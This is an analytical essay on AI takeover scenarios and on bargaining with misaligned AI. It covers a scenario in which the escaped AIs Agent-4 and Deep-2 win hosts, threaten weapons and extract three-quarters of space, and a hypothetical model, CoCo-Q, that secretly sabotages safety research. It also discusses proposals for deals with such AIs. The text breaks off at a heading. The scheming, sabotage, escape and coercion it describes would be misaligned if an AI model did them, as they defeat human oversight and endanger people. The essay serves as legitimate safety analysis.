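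The balance could shift if countries attacked each other's chip supplies. A reader thought Veld had badly underestimated this, because a country losing the race might destroy the factories. Veld replied that cyberattacks that ruin chips would provoke less retaliation than bombing, and that in a longer draft he had put the resulting slowdown at about 10 per cent. The reader expected a larger slowdown, because attackers could also target power supplies and employees. In the MIRI essay, Harms thought it "decently likely" that by August 2027 China would have at least blockaded Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips. A blockade would make the 15 per cent a greater sacrifice for the United States to give away, and more attractive to everyone else.

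### Why a government might choose an AI it distrusts

Agent-4 admits that leaders have reason to distrust it, and this may be its cleverest argument. It only has to look better than the alternative. Suppose hosting is worth *h* to a country if Agent-4 keeps its word and nothing if it doesn't. Let *p* be the chance that it does, *s* the cost of sanctions and *u* the value of relying on the United States. Hosting is the better choice when

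*p* × *h* − *s* > *u*, or *p* > (*u* + *s*) / *h*.

With invented values of 60 for *h*, 5 for *s* and 30 for *u*, a government should host Agent-4 only if it thinks the chance of honest service is above 58 per cent. If the government becomes convinced that the Americans will reduce it to a client state, *u* might fall to 10, and a chance of 25 per cent would then be enough. Agent-4 can therefore win hosts by damaging the reputation of the United States, without improving its own.

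The sanctions raise *s* and the shared compute raises *u*, so the American response targets the right quantities. But Washington does not promise access to any model after the current Elara-3, and a country that depends on American data centres can lose its access in a later dispute. A binding promise of future models, or better evidence against Agent-4, might win over more governments than extra chips would. Foreign governments see only a redacted report of an ambiguous test, and it comes from the country that would gain most if they believed it.

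Each government also has to consider what the others are doing. Once a dozen countries run Agent-4, a thirteenth that refuses does little to prevent a takeover, would suffer from one as much as the hosts would, and gives up whatever help Agent-4 provides. Every government could therefore have a reason to host Agent-4 even if all of them would be safer if none did. The copies in other countries also undermine the promise that a host can shut Agent-4 down, because they would keep running.

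Veld doesn't explain why countries that fear the United States would turn to a fugitive AI before turning to China. China has Deep-2, which is about as capable as Agent-4 and is backed by a powerful state. Nobody outside the two AIs' partnership knows that Deep-2 is misaligned. If China had offered Deep-2 abroad, Agent-4 might have found far fewer hosts, although this would have hurt Agent-4 less than it seems, since the two AIs are allies.

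### Finding a model on a server

The inspections depend on recognising Agent-4 by a distinctive signature that it can't easily disguise. Researchers develop a test for this with Elara-3's help. Veld calls this "a point of high uncertainty" and thinks it quite possible that Agent-4 could defeat such a test. If it did, inspectors would have to check everything that runs on the servers. Governments would find that much more intrusive, and presumably fewer would agree to it.

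Even a good test can miss copies, because the auditors visit only periodically and check only large data centres. Agent-4 has already run on mining farms and small clouds, so a government could sign up, take the American compute and keep a few copies somewhere else. If each visit had a 40 per cent chance of finding hidden copies and the visits were independent, the copies would have a 13 per cent chance (0.6⁴) of getting through four visits. But if Agent-4 has found a disguise that defeats the test, the disguise will work on every visit, and more visits won't help.

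The inspections would still make it harder to run Agent-4 on a large scale, which a host would need to do to get much more than advice from it. Refusals would also help the United States decide where to look, because a country with nothing to hide gives up free compute by refusing. A few such countries would refuse anyway. India, for example, might object to American auditors in its data centres whether or not it wanted Agent-4.

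### A government alarmed at the right moment

Several readers found Veld's governments too competent. One doubted that four deaths in a hospital would change anything, and guessed that it would take about 10,000. The same reader expected the public to ignore the evidence against Agent-4 after a day, or to demand an end to AI instead of better alignment. Veld replied that in his story job losses and wider use of powerful models also help alert people to the danger, and that the boldest measures come from the president, whom the defence and intelligence agencies advise directly. He also thought it plausible that people wouldn't care until it was too late.

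A slower government response could remove Agent-4's reason to look for hosts. If nobody ordered a shutdown, Agent-4 could stay at OpenBrain and design its successor, as it does in the race ending of AI 2027. Another reader thought the United States would only pretend to shut Agent-4 down and would keep it as a secret cyberweapon, which might also give it a reason to stay. The scenario only works if the government is alarmed enough to give up its most capable AI but discovers the danger too late to keep the weights from leaving.

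The scenario also depends on governments moving very fast. Agent-4 publishes its weights on 5 November, and by the end of the month the United States has designed its offer, its allies have joined the sanctions and some hosts have let an AI choose military targets. In comments that accompany the story, Kokotajlo says that so much upheaval in a few months, followed by a treaty, feels "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's exercises, but he thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or the crisis might have led to a world war.

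## How three AIs settle, and whether the bargain makes sense

In Steven Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project, Agent-4 and Deep-2 provoke a crisis in December 2027, before Elara-3, the aligned American AI, can overtake them. Much of their 10 per cent chance of a takeover depends on turning humans against each other.

On 4 December, an Iranian drone swarm hits a major Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the attack defensive and says more will follow until the United States stops developing stronger AI. Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response.

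The White House is tempted to carry on regardless, since the United States has just regained its lead. Elara-3 argues against this. Dismissing such threats might normally be rational, because the people making them fear retaliation, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of these threats and don't share that fear. Veld explains that the two AIs expect to become irrelevant once the Americans pull ahead, so survival alone is worth little to them. They also value control of whole galaxies so highly that they would risk destruction for it.

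The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude from this that they probably can't provoke a war large enough to let them win, so they contact Elara-3 directly, without human monitoring. They say they have conventional and biological weapons and will use everything they have if they must, but would rather settle. They care little about Earth and will leave it alone in return for a share of the rest of the universe.

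The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space and Agent-4 25 per cent. Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much more powerful than any of Agent-4's hosts.

Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which decides to accept. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments only about a public arms control treaty that will halt AI development. By the end of the year, the United States, China and the few other countries with enough compute to threaten a pause have signed it.

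### Switching off the chips

As in AI 2027, the AIs plan to enforce both the treaty and their secret terms with a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. It will run on new chips that can't run anything else, and making enough of them will take nearly a year.

Until then, the signatories rely on measures that inspectors can check by looking. They switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, which makes it impossible to train a new model on them. Intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips and hope to keep them below 5 per cent of the world total. The United States also uses mass surveillance to make sure Agent-4 isn't adding to its biological weapons.

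An overlooked five per cent of compute would be half as much as the treaty leaves running, and its owners would have no reason to cut the cables. By the figures in AI 2027, it could run about a million copies of Agent-3.

The shutdown mainly affects research, because only 13 per cent of AI compute was serving customers beforehand. Even if all the compute still running served customers, they would have nearly a quarter less than before. AI companies ration access and withdraw their most expensive models, and the economy is in disarray. Some people want to abandon the treaty, but all three AIs advise governments to keep to it.

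During 2028, technicians fit large data centres with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm nobody is using the servers for training, so the fast connections can go back in. The first new chips arrive in the spring, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. A speed limit on AI development then replaces the ban. Veld notes that the early measures work only because people had invested in them in advance.

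In later decades, Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave for space. Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which realise too late that their AIs have betrayed them. Humans settle other galaxies under a US-led world government, but permanently lose three-quarters of space.

### Fearon's bargaining model of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon models how the cost of a war leaves room for a deal. He imagines two sides dividing $100. A war would cost each side $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each on average.

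The same reasoning applies to an AI and humanity. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning, and let *a* and *h* be what a war would cost the AI and the humans, measured as shares of the prize. Fighting is worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to the humans. If the AI's share in a settlement is *x*, both sides prefer the settlement when

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *h*.

This interval is the bargaining range. If *p* is 0.10 and each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, the range runs from 5 to 15 per cent. Agent-4 and Deep-2 together get 75 per cent. For humans, that settlement is at least as good as a war only if 0.10 + *h* is at least 0.75, so *h* must be at least 0.65. Humans would have to lose 65 per cent of the value of everything at stake by fighting a war they would probably win.

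Fearon measures costs against the prize, so an *h* of 0.65 is harder to reach when the prize is most of the universe. Someone who valued every galaxy equally would see even a terrible war on Earth as a tiny loss. For them, *h* could be 0.65 only if the war was likely to ruin humanity's whole future, but in the story Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out conflict.

### When a quarter of space is enough

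Veld acknowledges that the two AIs ask for more than their strength would justify. They can because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, and because it is risk-averse, like the humans it represents. A risk-averse person prefers a safe, smaller gain to a gamble worth more on average.

Risk aversion would have to be very strong to justify the deal by itself. Leaving aside the damage from fighting, humans have a 90 per cent chance of getting everything if they go to war, so they should accept a quarter of space only if it is at least 90 per cent as good as the whole. Many people might say that it is, since a quarter of the universe is already unimaginably large, but economists often assume much milder risk aversion. If the value of space rose with the square root of the amount, a quarter would be half as good as the whole, and humans would reject any share below 81 per cent.

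The deal is easier to defend if people care mostly about Earth, which they keep. Let *E* be Earth's share of everything humans value, with the rest spread evenly over space, and let *c* be the harm a war would do on the same scale. The settlement is worth *E* + 0.25 × (1 − *E*), and a war is worth 0.90 − *c*. Humans should settle when

*E* ≥ (0.65 − *c*) / 0.75.

If the war did no harm apart from the risk of losing, Earth would have to make up 87 per cent of what people value. If it destroyed a fifth of what they value, 60 per cent would be enough.

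The two sides could settle anywhere in the bargaining range. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) picks a point using a rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash. Under this rule, two sides with equal bargaining power choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Suppose Earth is 80 per cent of what humans value and a war would destroy 18 per cent of the total. On a scale of 100, humans get 72 from a war and 85 from the settlement, a gain of 13. The AIs don't care about Earth or the costs of fighting, so they get 10 from a war and 75 from the settlement, a gain of 65. No other division of space gives a larger product.

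These values are invented to fit, but they show that an ordinary bargain could produce the 75 per cent figure. The result depends heavily on how much people value Earth. If Earth were only 60 per cent of what they valued, the same rule would give the AIs 40 per cent of space.

In the story, nobody asks the public how much it values space, because only the highest levels of the US government know about the division. Agent-4 and Deep-2 abandon the governments that trusted them, and the United States ends up leading the world, which is a gain for those officials that the percentages leave out.

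### Proving strength without giving it away

Two rational sides might fail to agree even when a bargaining range exists, and one reason Fearon gives is private information. If each side in the $100 example is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no division can satisfy both. They could in principle compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate.

A reader commenting on the scenario at the AI Futures Project saw a problem in Agent-4's offer. Agent-4 has to convince Elara-3 that it has terrible weapons, but it has worked hard to hide them, and showing them would help Elara-3 destroy them. Japan had the same problem before its 1904 war with Russia. It was stronger than most Russian leaders thought, but they would not have believed it if it had said so, and explaining how it planned to win might have prevented the victory.

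The problem is smaller in the story because Elara-3 already suspects that the weapons exist. Agent-4 could also reveal one stockpile and keep the others hidden. That would show it wasn't entirely bluffing, but Elara-3 would still have to guess how much was hidden.

With the invented values above, the size of the arsenal matters more than the AIs' chance of winning. If Elara-3 put that chance at 2 per cent instead of 10, a war would be worth 80 to humans, and they should still take the settlement at 85. But if it also thought that the weapons were mostly a bluff and a war would destroy only 5, fighting would be worth 93, more than the settlement. The AIs have been hiding how much damage they could do, but they would have to prove it to get the settlement they want.

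In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI and expects this kind of misjudgement to be common. He observes that nobody can convert a score on an AI test into a chance of military victory, and that there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Leaders who can't imagine an AI as an independent opponent may not think of bargaining with it. In Veld's story these problems matter less because the negotiators are all AIs, and Elara-3 can explain the danger to the White House.

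Mohseni argues that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has reason to hide its abilities, even if it is aligned. Once it starts making threats, it has reason to exaggerate its abilities instead. Tests run before an escape may therefore underestimate what an AI can do, and its claims in a negotiation may overstate it.

### Promises from a side that is gaining power

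Even if the two sides agree about their strength, they may not be able to trust each other's promises. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can safely trust an agreement.

The difficulty is worst when power is shifting. The side gaining power can promise to keep today's terms, but once it is stronger it can demand better ones. The weakening side may therefore attack while it still has a chance. In Fearon's account, it does so because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear being attacked.

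In Veld's story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are the side growing weaker. Suppose the whole future is worth 100, and the coming year accounts for 1 of that. The AIs have a 10 per cent chance of winning now and will have a 1 per cent chance in a year. Attacking now is worth 10 to them, minus whatever they would lose in the war. If they wait, the most that humans can give them now is everything for a year, which is worth 1. After that, with a 1 per cent chance of winning, they can bargain for at most about 1 more. Waiting is therefore worth no more than 2, so they should attack if they would lose less than 8 in a war.

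An AI that cares about the distant future is therefore very hard to persuade to make a deal with anything humans can give it immediately. To agree, it needs a share of the future, and it needs to believe that humans will still honour the agreement when it can no longer punish them for breaking it.

Goldstein considers the reverse case, in which AIs grow stronger through better training and self-improvement, and humans are tempted to strike first. In Mohseni's similar model, humans can halt the development of more independent AI after the first of two periods, and they do so if the later bargain would leave them worse off. Stopping may waste gains that both sides could have shared, and a reliable promise would prevent this. Veld's humans are in a better position because their own AI is improving fastest, but that also makes their promises hard to believe.

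*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately. This helps explain why the AIs insist on such a drastic shutdown. With most chips off and the cables cut, Elara-3 can't keep improving, so its opponents lose less by waiting. The surveillance of Agent-4 guards against the opposite shift, in which Agent-4 develops a decisive weapon while American data centres are shut down.

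Surprise attacks create a similar problem. Fearon points out that a peace must give each side more than it could get by striking first. Suppose the AIs have a 10 per cent chance of winning if they attack first but only 2 per cent if the Americans do. The United States would then gain from a surprise attack if the AIs' share were more than 0.02 + *h*. With *h* at 0.65, that limit is 67 per cent, which is less than the AIs were promised. The Americans would be less tempted if striking first gave them little advantage, which may be true here because copies of Agent-4 are running in more than a dozen countries.

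The alliance between Agent-4 and Deep-2 needs no enforcer, because neither can seize power alone. Veld thinks an alliance without an enforcer would not have worked between them and Elara-3, because Elara-3 might soon have been able to defeat them without help.

### The enforcer

Consensus-1 is meant to enforce the bargain, as it does in AI 2027. Veld compares it to a government that people obey because it also protects them from their neighbours. Whether the bargain is kept no longer depends on what Elara-3 or Agent-4 will want in ten years, provided Consensus-1 has the goals they agreed on.

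The AIs that design the enforcer are fairly confident of this but not certain, because alignment is difficult even for them. Humans have less basis for confidence. Mohseni argues that an enforcer whose rules still bind after humans have lost their power only moves the alignment question to the enforcer. Here, two of the enforcer's three designers are misaligned, and the White House depends on Elara-3 to notice if they cheat.

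A reader at the AI Futures Project doubted that humans would keep any real control. As Consensus-1 took on more of the world's management, the officials supervising it could only approve decisions they were unable to check. Consensus-1 might eventually mislead them to keep them calm. The reader assumed that it would put stability above its instructions, contrary to its designers' intent. But in the story, humans have no independent way to tell whether the designers succeeded.

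Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt the development of more capable AI, because a device's terms reflect how much power each side has when they agree on it. Veld's characters do this fairly early. The United States has most of the world's compute and an AI on its side, but still gives up three-quarters of space. Mohseni also warns that a device must keep binding a party that may later become clever enough to defeat it.

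A peaceful agreement may also leave some people worse off than they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it could get without a deal, and Mohseni notes that the threat of conflict can reduce that amount to less than the side originally had. Americans in the story probably end up better off than before, but the Chinese leadership loses control of China.

Veld reused Consensus-1 only after trying an ending without it. He then tried one in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both endings ran into problems. He isn't sure whether he lacked imagination or had found something real about such conflicts.

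### Dividing what can't be divided

Fearon's third obstacle is an indivisible prize, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He finds this less convincing than the other two, because the sides can usually add a payment, trade one issue for another or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell treats indivisibility as another commitment problem. Even if both sides prefer a lottery to a war, the loser could still fight instead of accepting the result.

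Space is easy to divide, at least in theory, and although Earth is harder, the AIs don't want it. Everybody can also recognise the boundary between Earth and space. Goldstein worries that wars between humans and AIs would lack such boundaries, because AIs have no cities or coastlines and may run in data centres inside human cities. He suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. Veld's settlement also gives AIs their own territory, but on a much larger scale.

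The right to build stronger AI is harder to share. Goldstein points out that even a limited right to self-improvement gives an AI more power for the next dispute, so a compromise may undermine itself. The treaty avoids this by stopping everyone's research at once and letting it resume only when Consensus-1 can enforce a common limit.

### Giving in to threats

The settlement rewards Agent-4 and Deep-2 for provoking a crisis and stockpiling weapons. Other AIs might learn that this works, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 might later demand more. Fearon explains that a government may fight a destructive war over one dispute because conceding would suggest that it will concede in others. Small nations sometimes fight wars they expect to lose in order to become known as hard to subdue.

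Concessions are especially dangerous when they strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries then fought a war that neither wanted. The AIs' main benefit from this deal comes far in the future. They get no galaxies in 2028, and by the time they have any, Consensus-1 should be able to stop them from using that wealth to attack Earth. The delay is sensible, although it leaves the AIs relying on Consensus-1 to enforce their side of the bargain too.

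The AIs could still demand more before Consensus-1 is ready. On the earlier numbers, settling leaves humans 13 better off than fighting. If the Americans expected further demands to leave them worse off by more than 13, they would do better to refuse at the start. The shutdown limits the AIs' growth, which makes new threats less dangerous, but it also takes away the compute that would have let Elara-3 overwhelm them.

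Powell argues that a country may also prefer war if it expects deterring an enemy forever to do it more harm than fighting to remove the threat. The temporary measures of early 2028 would soon meet that condition if they had no end date, because they cripple the economy and require intrusive surveillance. The prospect of replacing them within a year makes them easier to accept.

The risk of encouraging other AIs to make threats depends on how many will have the chance. If Consensus-1 controls nearly all AI development, very few may get it. Keeping the division of space secret also hides the reward for making threats, but a future AI could probably work out why the Americans had suddenly stopped while they were ahead.

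Elara-3 could have tried to protect itself from blackmail by committing in advance never to give in. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict, because parties may make incompatible commitments. If Agent-4 had bound itself to attack unless it and Deep-2 got 75 per cent, and Elara-3 had bound itself to offer no more than 20, the two sides would have fought over a prize they could have shared.

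### Why other governments would sign

The same reader who asked how Agent-4 could prove its strength also asked why other countries would join the treaty. Those countries don't know about Consensus-1's secret purpose, and to them the United States seems to be giving up a winning position for no reason. They might conclude that Elara-3 is misaligned and the Americans need time to fix it. Some countries have also worked with Agent-4 for weeks and begun to trust it.

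In the scenario, they have several reasons to sign anyway. Many have been demanding that the United States stop, and the treaty appears to give them that. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that Fearon's commitment problem creates a serious risk of pre-emptive war before any one state builds superintelligence. Russia and China would therefore have reason to threaten the United States, and to welcome a halt, even if no AI were manipulating them. The Americans also lose the most compute in the shutdown. If they own 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China owns 10 per cent, a 90 per cent cut leaves the United States with 7 per cent of the original total and China with 1 per cent.

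This changes the absolute gap but leaves the ratio at seven to one, so a suspicious Chinese official would still worry about what happens when the chips come back on. Veld says the leaders accept because their AIs can easily deceive them, they have few alternatives to war, and they think the treaty is much narrower than it is. Only the countries with a lot of compute need to sign, so a few sceptical governments can't stop the treaty.

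Their suspicions prove justified when Elara-3 later helps overthrow some of them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading country could make a promise not to overthrow other governments more believable. The country could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that defines how its AIs should behave. But present training methods don't always produce the behaviour such a document describes, and foreign governments would need some way to check. In Veld's story the Americans make no such promise.

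### If the settlement collapsed

The AIs keep their takeover plans ready throughout 2028 in case the treaty fails. Veld thinks it's plausible that the treaty would fail, and that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would then try to take over and a world war would follow. He finds it hard to say whether the treaty is more likely to hold or fail, and wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

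Fearon's model can't settle the question either. *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 article by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out in a particular case depends partly on chance. In the months before Consensus-1 is running, an undeclared data centre, a false report of one or a government that loses patience with the shutdown could end the peace.

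## Proposals to make a deal before any escape

When Agent-4 and Deep-2 open talks with Elara-3, they already have hidden weapons and friendly governments, and humans have to give up three-quarters of space for peace. Several researchers think AI companies should make offers much earlier, to an AI that is still inside the company and has little chance of taking over. Such an AI would probably accept far less, and it could help prevent a takeover by later models.

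Tom Davidson made an early version of this case in *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* (2023). He wanted humans to commit to rewarding cooperative AIs after superintelligence arrives, when it would be very easy to check which ones had cooperated. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris developed the idea in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). Early schemers are adversarially misaligned AIs that hide their aims and are too weak to take over.

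### CoCo-Q and CoCo-R

The scenario begins in March 2028. An AI company has automated all its software engineering with a model named CoCo-Q, which reasons in a form that humans can't read. A few researchers direct large fleets of AI agents, each about ten times as productive as the engineers they replaced. The safety team is hurrying to prepare for the next model, CoCo-R. The team doesn't know whether CoCo-Q is scheming, and it is losing confidence in its tests because a model might hide what it can do. There has been no major incident, so company leaders and governments see no reason to slow down.

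CoCo-Q wants to dominate the future but knows that it couldn't defeat the company, let alone humanity. It usually does what people ask. Occasionally it sabotages safety research, because that research might expose it or change its goals, and because bad work in that field is hard to spot. It finds several security holes in its data centre, but none offers a good enough chance of gaining power to justify the risk of getting caught. CoCo-Q never attempts a takeover, and nobody learns that it is misaligned.

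In December the company deploys CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and can do all the company's AI research. This eventually leads to a takeover. Stastny and his co-authors think a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented the deployment by giving the company a warning and better safety research.

### What each side would get

The company would mainly ask CoCo-Q for disclosure and honest work. CoCo-Q could show that it can plot without its monitors noticing, point out the security holes, and reveal any signals its copies use to coordinate. It would also stop sabotaging safety research and offer its best ideas.

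In return, the company would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. CoCo-Q could spend it on anything harmless, such as a favourite cause or compute for working out what it really values. It could have part of the money once the company had checked part of its work. The rest would stay invested until society had stabilised and better tools could show from stored records whether CoCo-Q had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research sees another advantage in the delay, because CoCo-Q would collect the rest only if humans were still in control and so would have a reason to want them to be.

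Lukas Finnveden, in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), expects most of the benefit of deals with AIs to come from a few pieces of information, above all the fact that a model is misaligned. He would therefore pay for results instead of labour. For example, a company might let an AI direct $1 billion of harmless spending in exchange for convincing evidence of its own misalignment. For AIs that help without negotiating first, he suggests a general promise to repay them enough that they don't regret it. He advises against threatening or punishing AIs to make them behave.

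### Why weaker AIs are likelier partners

Redwood Research counts a misaligned AI as early if it has at most about a 1 per cent chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Such an AI also expects more capable models to replace it soon. Its goals would then prevail only if a later AI took over and chose to serve them.

CoCo-Q has little reason to expect its successor, CoCo-R, to advance its goals. CoCo-R might have similar goals by chance, but training could produce many different ones. CoCo-Q could try to shape CoCo-R, as Agent-4 does with Agent-5, but it would have to work secretly and with less feedback than its developer, which failed at the same problem. It could also help CoCo-R and hope for a reward, which the Redwood post compares to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will pay. But the two can't agree on terms before CoCo-R exists, whereas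 CoCo-Q can already negotiate with humans.

The period in which deals are useful could be very short. Alexa Pan, a researcher at Redwood, writes in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) that if takeoff is fast enough, one model may be so easy to control that nobody needs a deal, and the next may be so capable that even $100 billion wouldn't satisfy it.

### When an AI should accept

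Let *V* be what a successful takeover is worth to the AI and *p* its chance of success. Let *x* be the payment and *q* the chance that humans honour the promise. If a failed takeover and a broken promise are both worth nothing, an AI that values resources linearly should accept when

*q* × *x* > *p* × *V*.

For this AI, twice the resources are worth twice as much. A risk-averse AI gains less from each extra unit than from the one before. If *u* is the value it places on an amount of resources, it should accept when

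*q* × *u*(*x*) > *p* × *u*(*V*).

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill recommend aiming for *u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*αx*), where a larger *α* means more caution. This value never rises above 1, however large *x* becomes, so the whole universe is worth almost exactly 1. The condition then becomes *q* × (1 − e^(−*αx*)) > *p*, which gives

*x* > (1/*α*) × ln(*q* / (*q* − *p*)).

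Suppose the AI puts the chance that humans will pay at 40 per cent. The table uses invented chances of takeover and sets *α* at 0.01 per dollar, the example value in the Forethought report.

| Chance of takeover | Smallest offer to an AI that values resources linearly | Smallest offer to a risk-averse AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% of the universe | About $3 |
| 10% | 25% of the universe | About $29 |
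| 30% | 75% of the universe | About $139 |
| 50% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

In the last row, takeover is more likely than payment, so both AIs refuse any offer. In the other rows, the risk-averse AI would accept a very small payment. Thornley and MacAskill give a more extreme case, with a 50 per cent chance of takeover and a 51 per cent chance of payment. The risk-averse AI would accept about $394, equivalent to a wage of around 10 cents a day, while the linear AI would want 98 per cent of the universe. They recommend paying many times the minimum, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may have interests that matter morally.

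Finnveden illustrates how poor the terms could be for humans when dealing with a strong AI that values resources linearly. Suppose humans sincerely offer it half of all future resources, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that they would follow through. If the AI halves that chance again because it can't trust what it sees, the offer is worth 12.5 per cent of future resources to it, enough to deter a takeover attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success. Finnveden is hesitant about giving up so much to deter an attempt so unlikely to succeed.

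He is more optimistic about linear AIs with different goals. Each would lose if another took over, so even a modest share from humans might be its best prospect. Promises may add little for AIs with very modest wants. If one person in a thousand would give a thousandth of their wealth to AIs that had helped, those AIs could expect a millionth of everything even without a deal.

### Training AIs to settle for less

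Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would be risk-averse by default, so Forethought proposes training models to be. A company could offer a model $4 for certain or a coin flip for $10, reward the cautious choice, and let the model spend its winnings. If the company failed to give the model good goals, the model's caution might remain as a second defence. For example, an AI that wanted only paperclips would be tolerable if it preferred a few paperclips for certain to a gamble on turning the universe into paperclips.

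Such an AI would also be hard for a foreign government to lure away. If it saw a 51 per cent chance of getting $394 from its developer and a 50 per cent chance of getting the universe from a spy, it would choose the developer's offer. But an AI that was too cautious might steal $10 when it was nearly certain to succeed, instead of waiting for a larger but less certain wage.

The main uncertainty is whether caution learned on small bets would survive a real opportunity to take over the world. Kristina Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler version of this question in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, choose cautiously when the stakes were low, and then gave it choices with astronomically high stakes. Its caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly. This is encouraging,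 but Qwen3-8B had no real chance of taking over the world. Thornley, who worked on the experiment, and MacAskill acknowledge that an ambitious, scheming AI might fake caution throughout its training.

One reader on the EA Forum also thought that a company able to instil caution this reliably could presumably instil good goals too. The Forethought report's answer is that caution is easier to instil, because trainers can calculate which bet a cautious AI should choose but often can't tell whether an AI has followed complicated instructions properly.

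Another reader would rather have AIs that take risks, because a failed takeover attempt might warn people more clearly than a paid confession. Risk-averse AIs might also do nothing and wait for later models to take over. Someone in the same discussion replied that AIs won't attempt a takeover unless they have some chance of success, perhaps more than 1 per cent. That is a large risk to accept for a warning, and people could still dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction.

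### Why an AI might doubt the offer

An AI offered a deal has good reasons to suspect a trick. Its developer controls almost everything it sees, and researchers often test models in invented situations. Even if the offer is real, the developer can erase the AI's memory of the negotiation and keep what the AI revealed.

The AI might also lose its payment. Suppose a company transfers money to an account and gives the AI the password. The AI isn't a legal person, so it can't rely on a court to return the money if someone takes it, and many people may see nothing wrong with taking it. A promise about the distant future is even less reliable, since the company may not have the power to keep it by then.

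Pan uses an example to show how distrust can eliminate the range of prices that both sides would accept. An AI would help for $90 or more, and humans would pay up to $100. If each side sees only a 50% chance that the other will keep its word, the AI needs an offer of $180 to expect $90, but humans will pay no more than $50, so the deal fails. If the AI's minimum were $10 instead, it would need an offer of $20, and any price between $20 and $50 would suit both sides.

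Finnveden finds it somewhat reassuring that an AI humans can fool completely is probably not very dangerous. An AI that can tell truth from falsehood well enough to threaten a takeover may also recognise an honest offer. A reader of his notes objected that teaching an AI enough about the world to trust an offer might also help it take over.

Pan makes a related argument about models that do AI research inside a company. To be useful, these models need accurate knowledge of the field, including how well researchers can plant false beliefs in a model. They could use that knowledge to judge whether faking the evidence for an offer would take more resources than honouring it. But Pan thinks developers can tamper with every source of information that current models have, and suggests that companies consider stopping some research into planting false beliefs. Stopping it would make safety testing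 harder, because many tests rely on deceiving the model.

### Making promises easier to believe

The simplest remedy is to make small promises and keep them. Forethought expects capable AIs to give weight to a record of reliable payment, especially if the sums are trivial to the company. Pan prefers payments that the AI can verify at once and nobody can take back. Such payments don't depend on who runs the company in twenty years, but once the AI has been paid, it has less reason to keep behaving well.

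Companies could also adopt honesty policies. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal by Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton to mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag and compensate AIs that researchers deceive during safety tests. The tag would let the company keep running deceptive tests without making every offer suspect. But it would be useless if anyone ever attached it to a lie, or if the AI thought its developer had trained it to believe a false tag.

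A foundation or charitable trust would move the money out of the company's control. The AI would then need to trust the trustees more than the company, which might be under pressure from investors or rivals. The law doesn't yet provide for trustees who represent a misaligned AI, so Redwood Research would also choose people who care about the task.

The most ambitious proposal is to give AIs the legal right to own property and enforce contracts. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein argued for this in 2024. In their model, humans and an AI each decide whether to attack. Peace is worth 3,000 to each side and mutual attack 1,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000. Letting AIs trade with humans could change these values, because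 each side would then lose future gains from trade if it went to war.

Contract rights would help an AI facing the threat of theft, but only if it expected courts to keep protecting it after humans got what they wanted. These rights would also require new laws, which may not pass before the first AIs worth bargaining with exist. Pan thinks deals can work without contract rights.

People also need to check that the AI keeps its promises. Some evidence is easy to verify, such as a sudden large improvement on a task where the AI had been underperforming. It is much harder to check that an AI has done its best on alignment research or has no hidden plan to take over. Forethought suggests auditing samples of the research in depth, having a different AI criticise it, and holding back payment until people can judge it properly. These methods are good enough if the AI thinks it is more likely to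 be paid for good work than to rebel successfully or be paid for bad work.

### An offer to Claude

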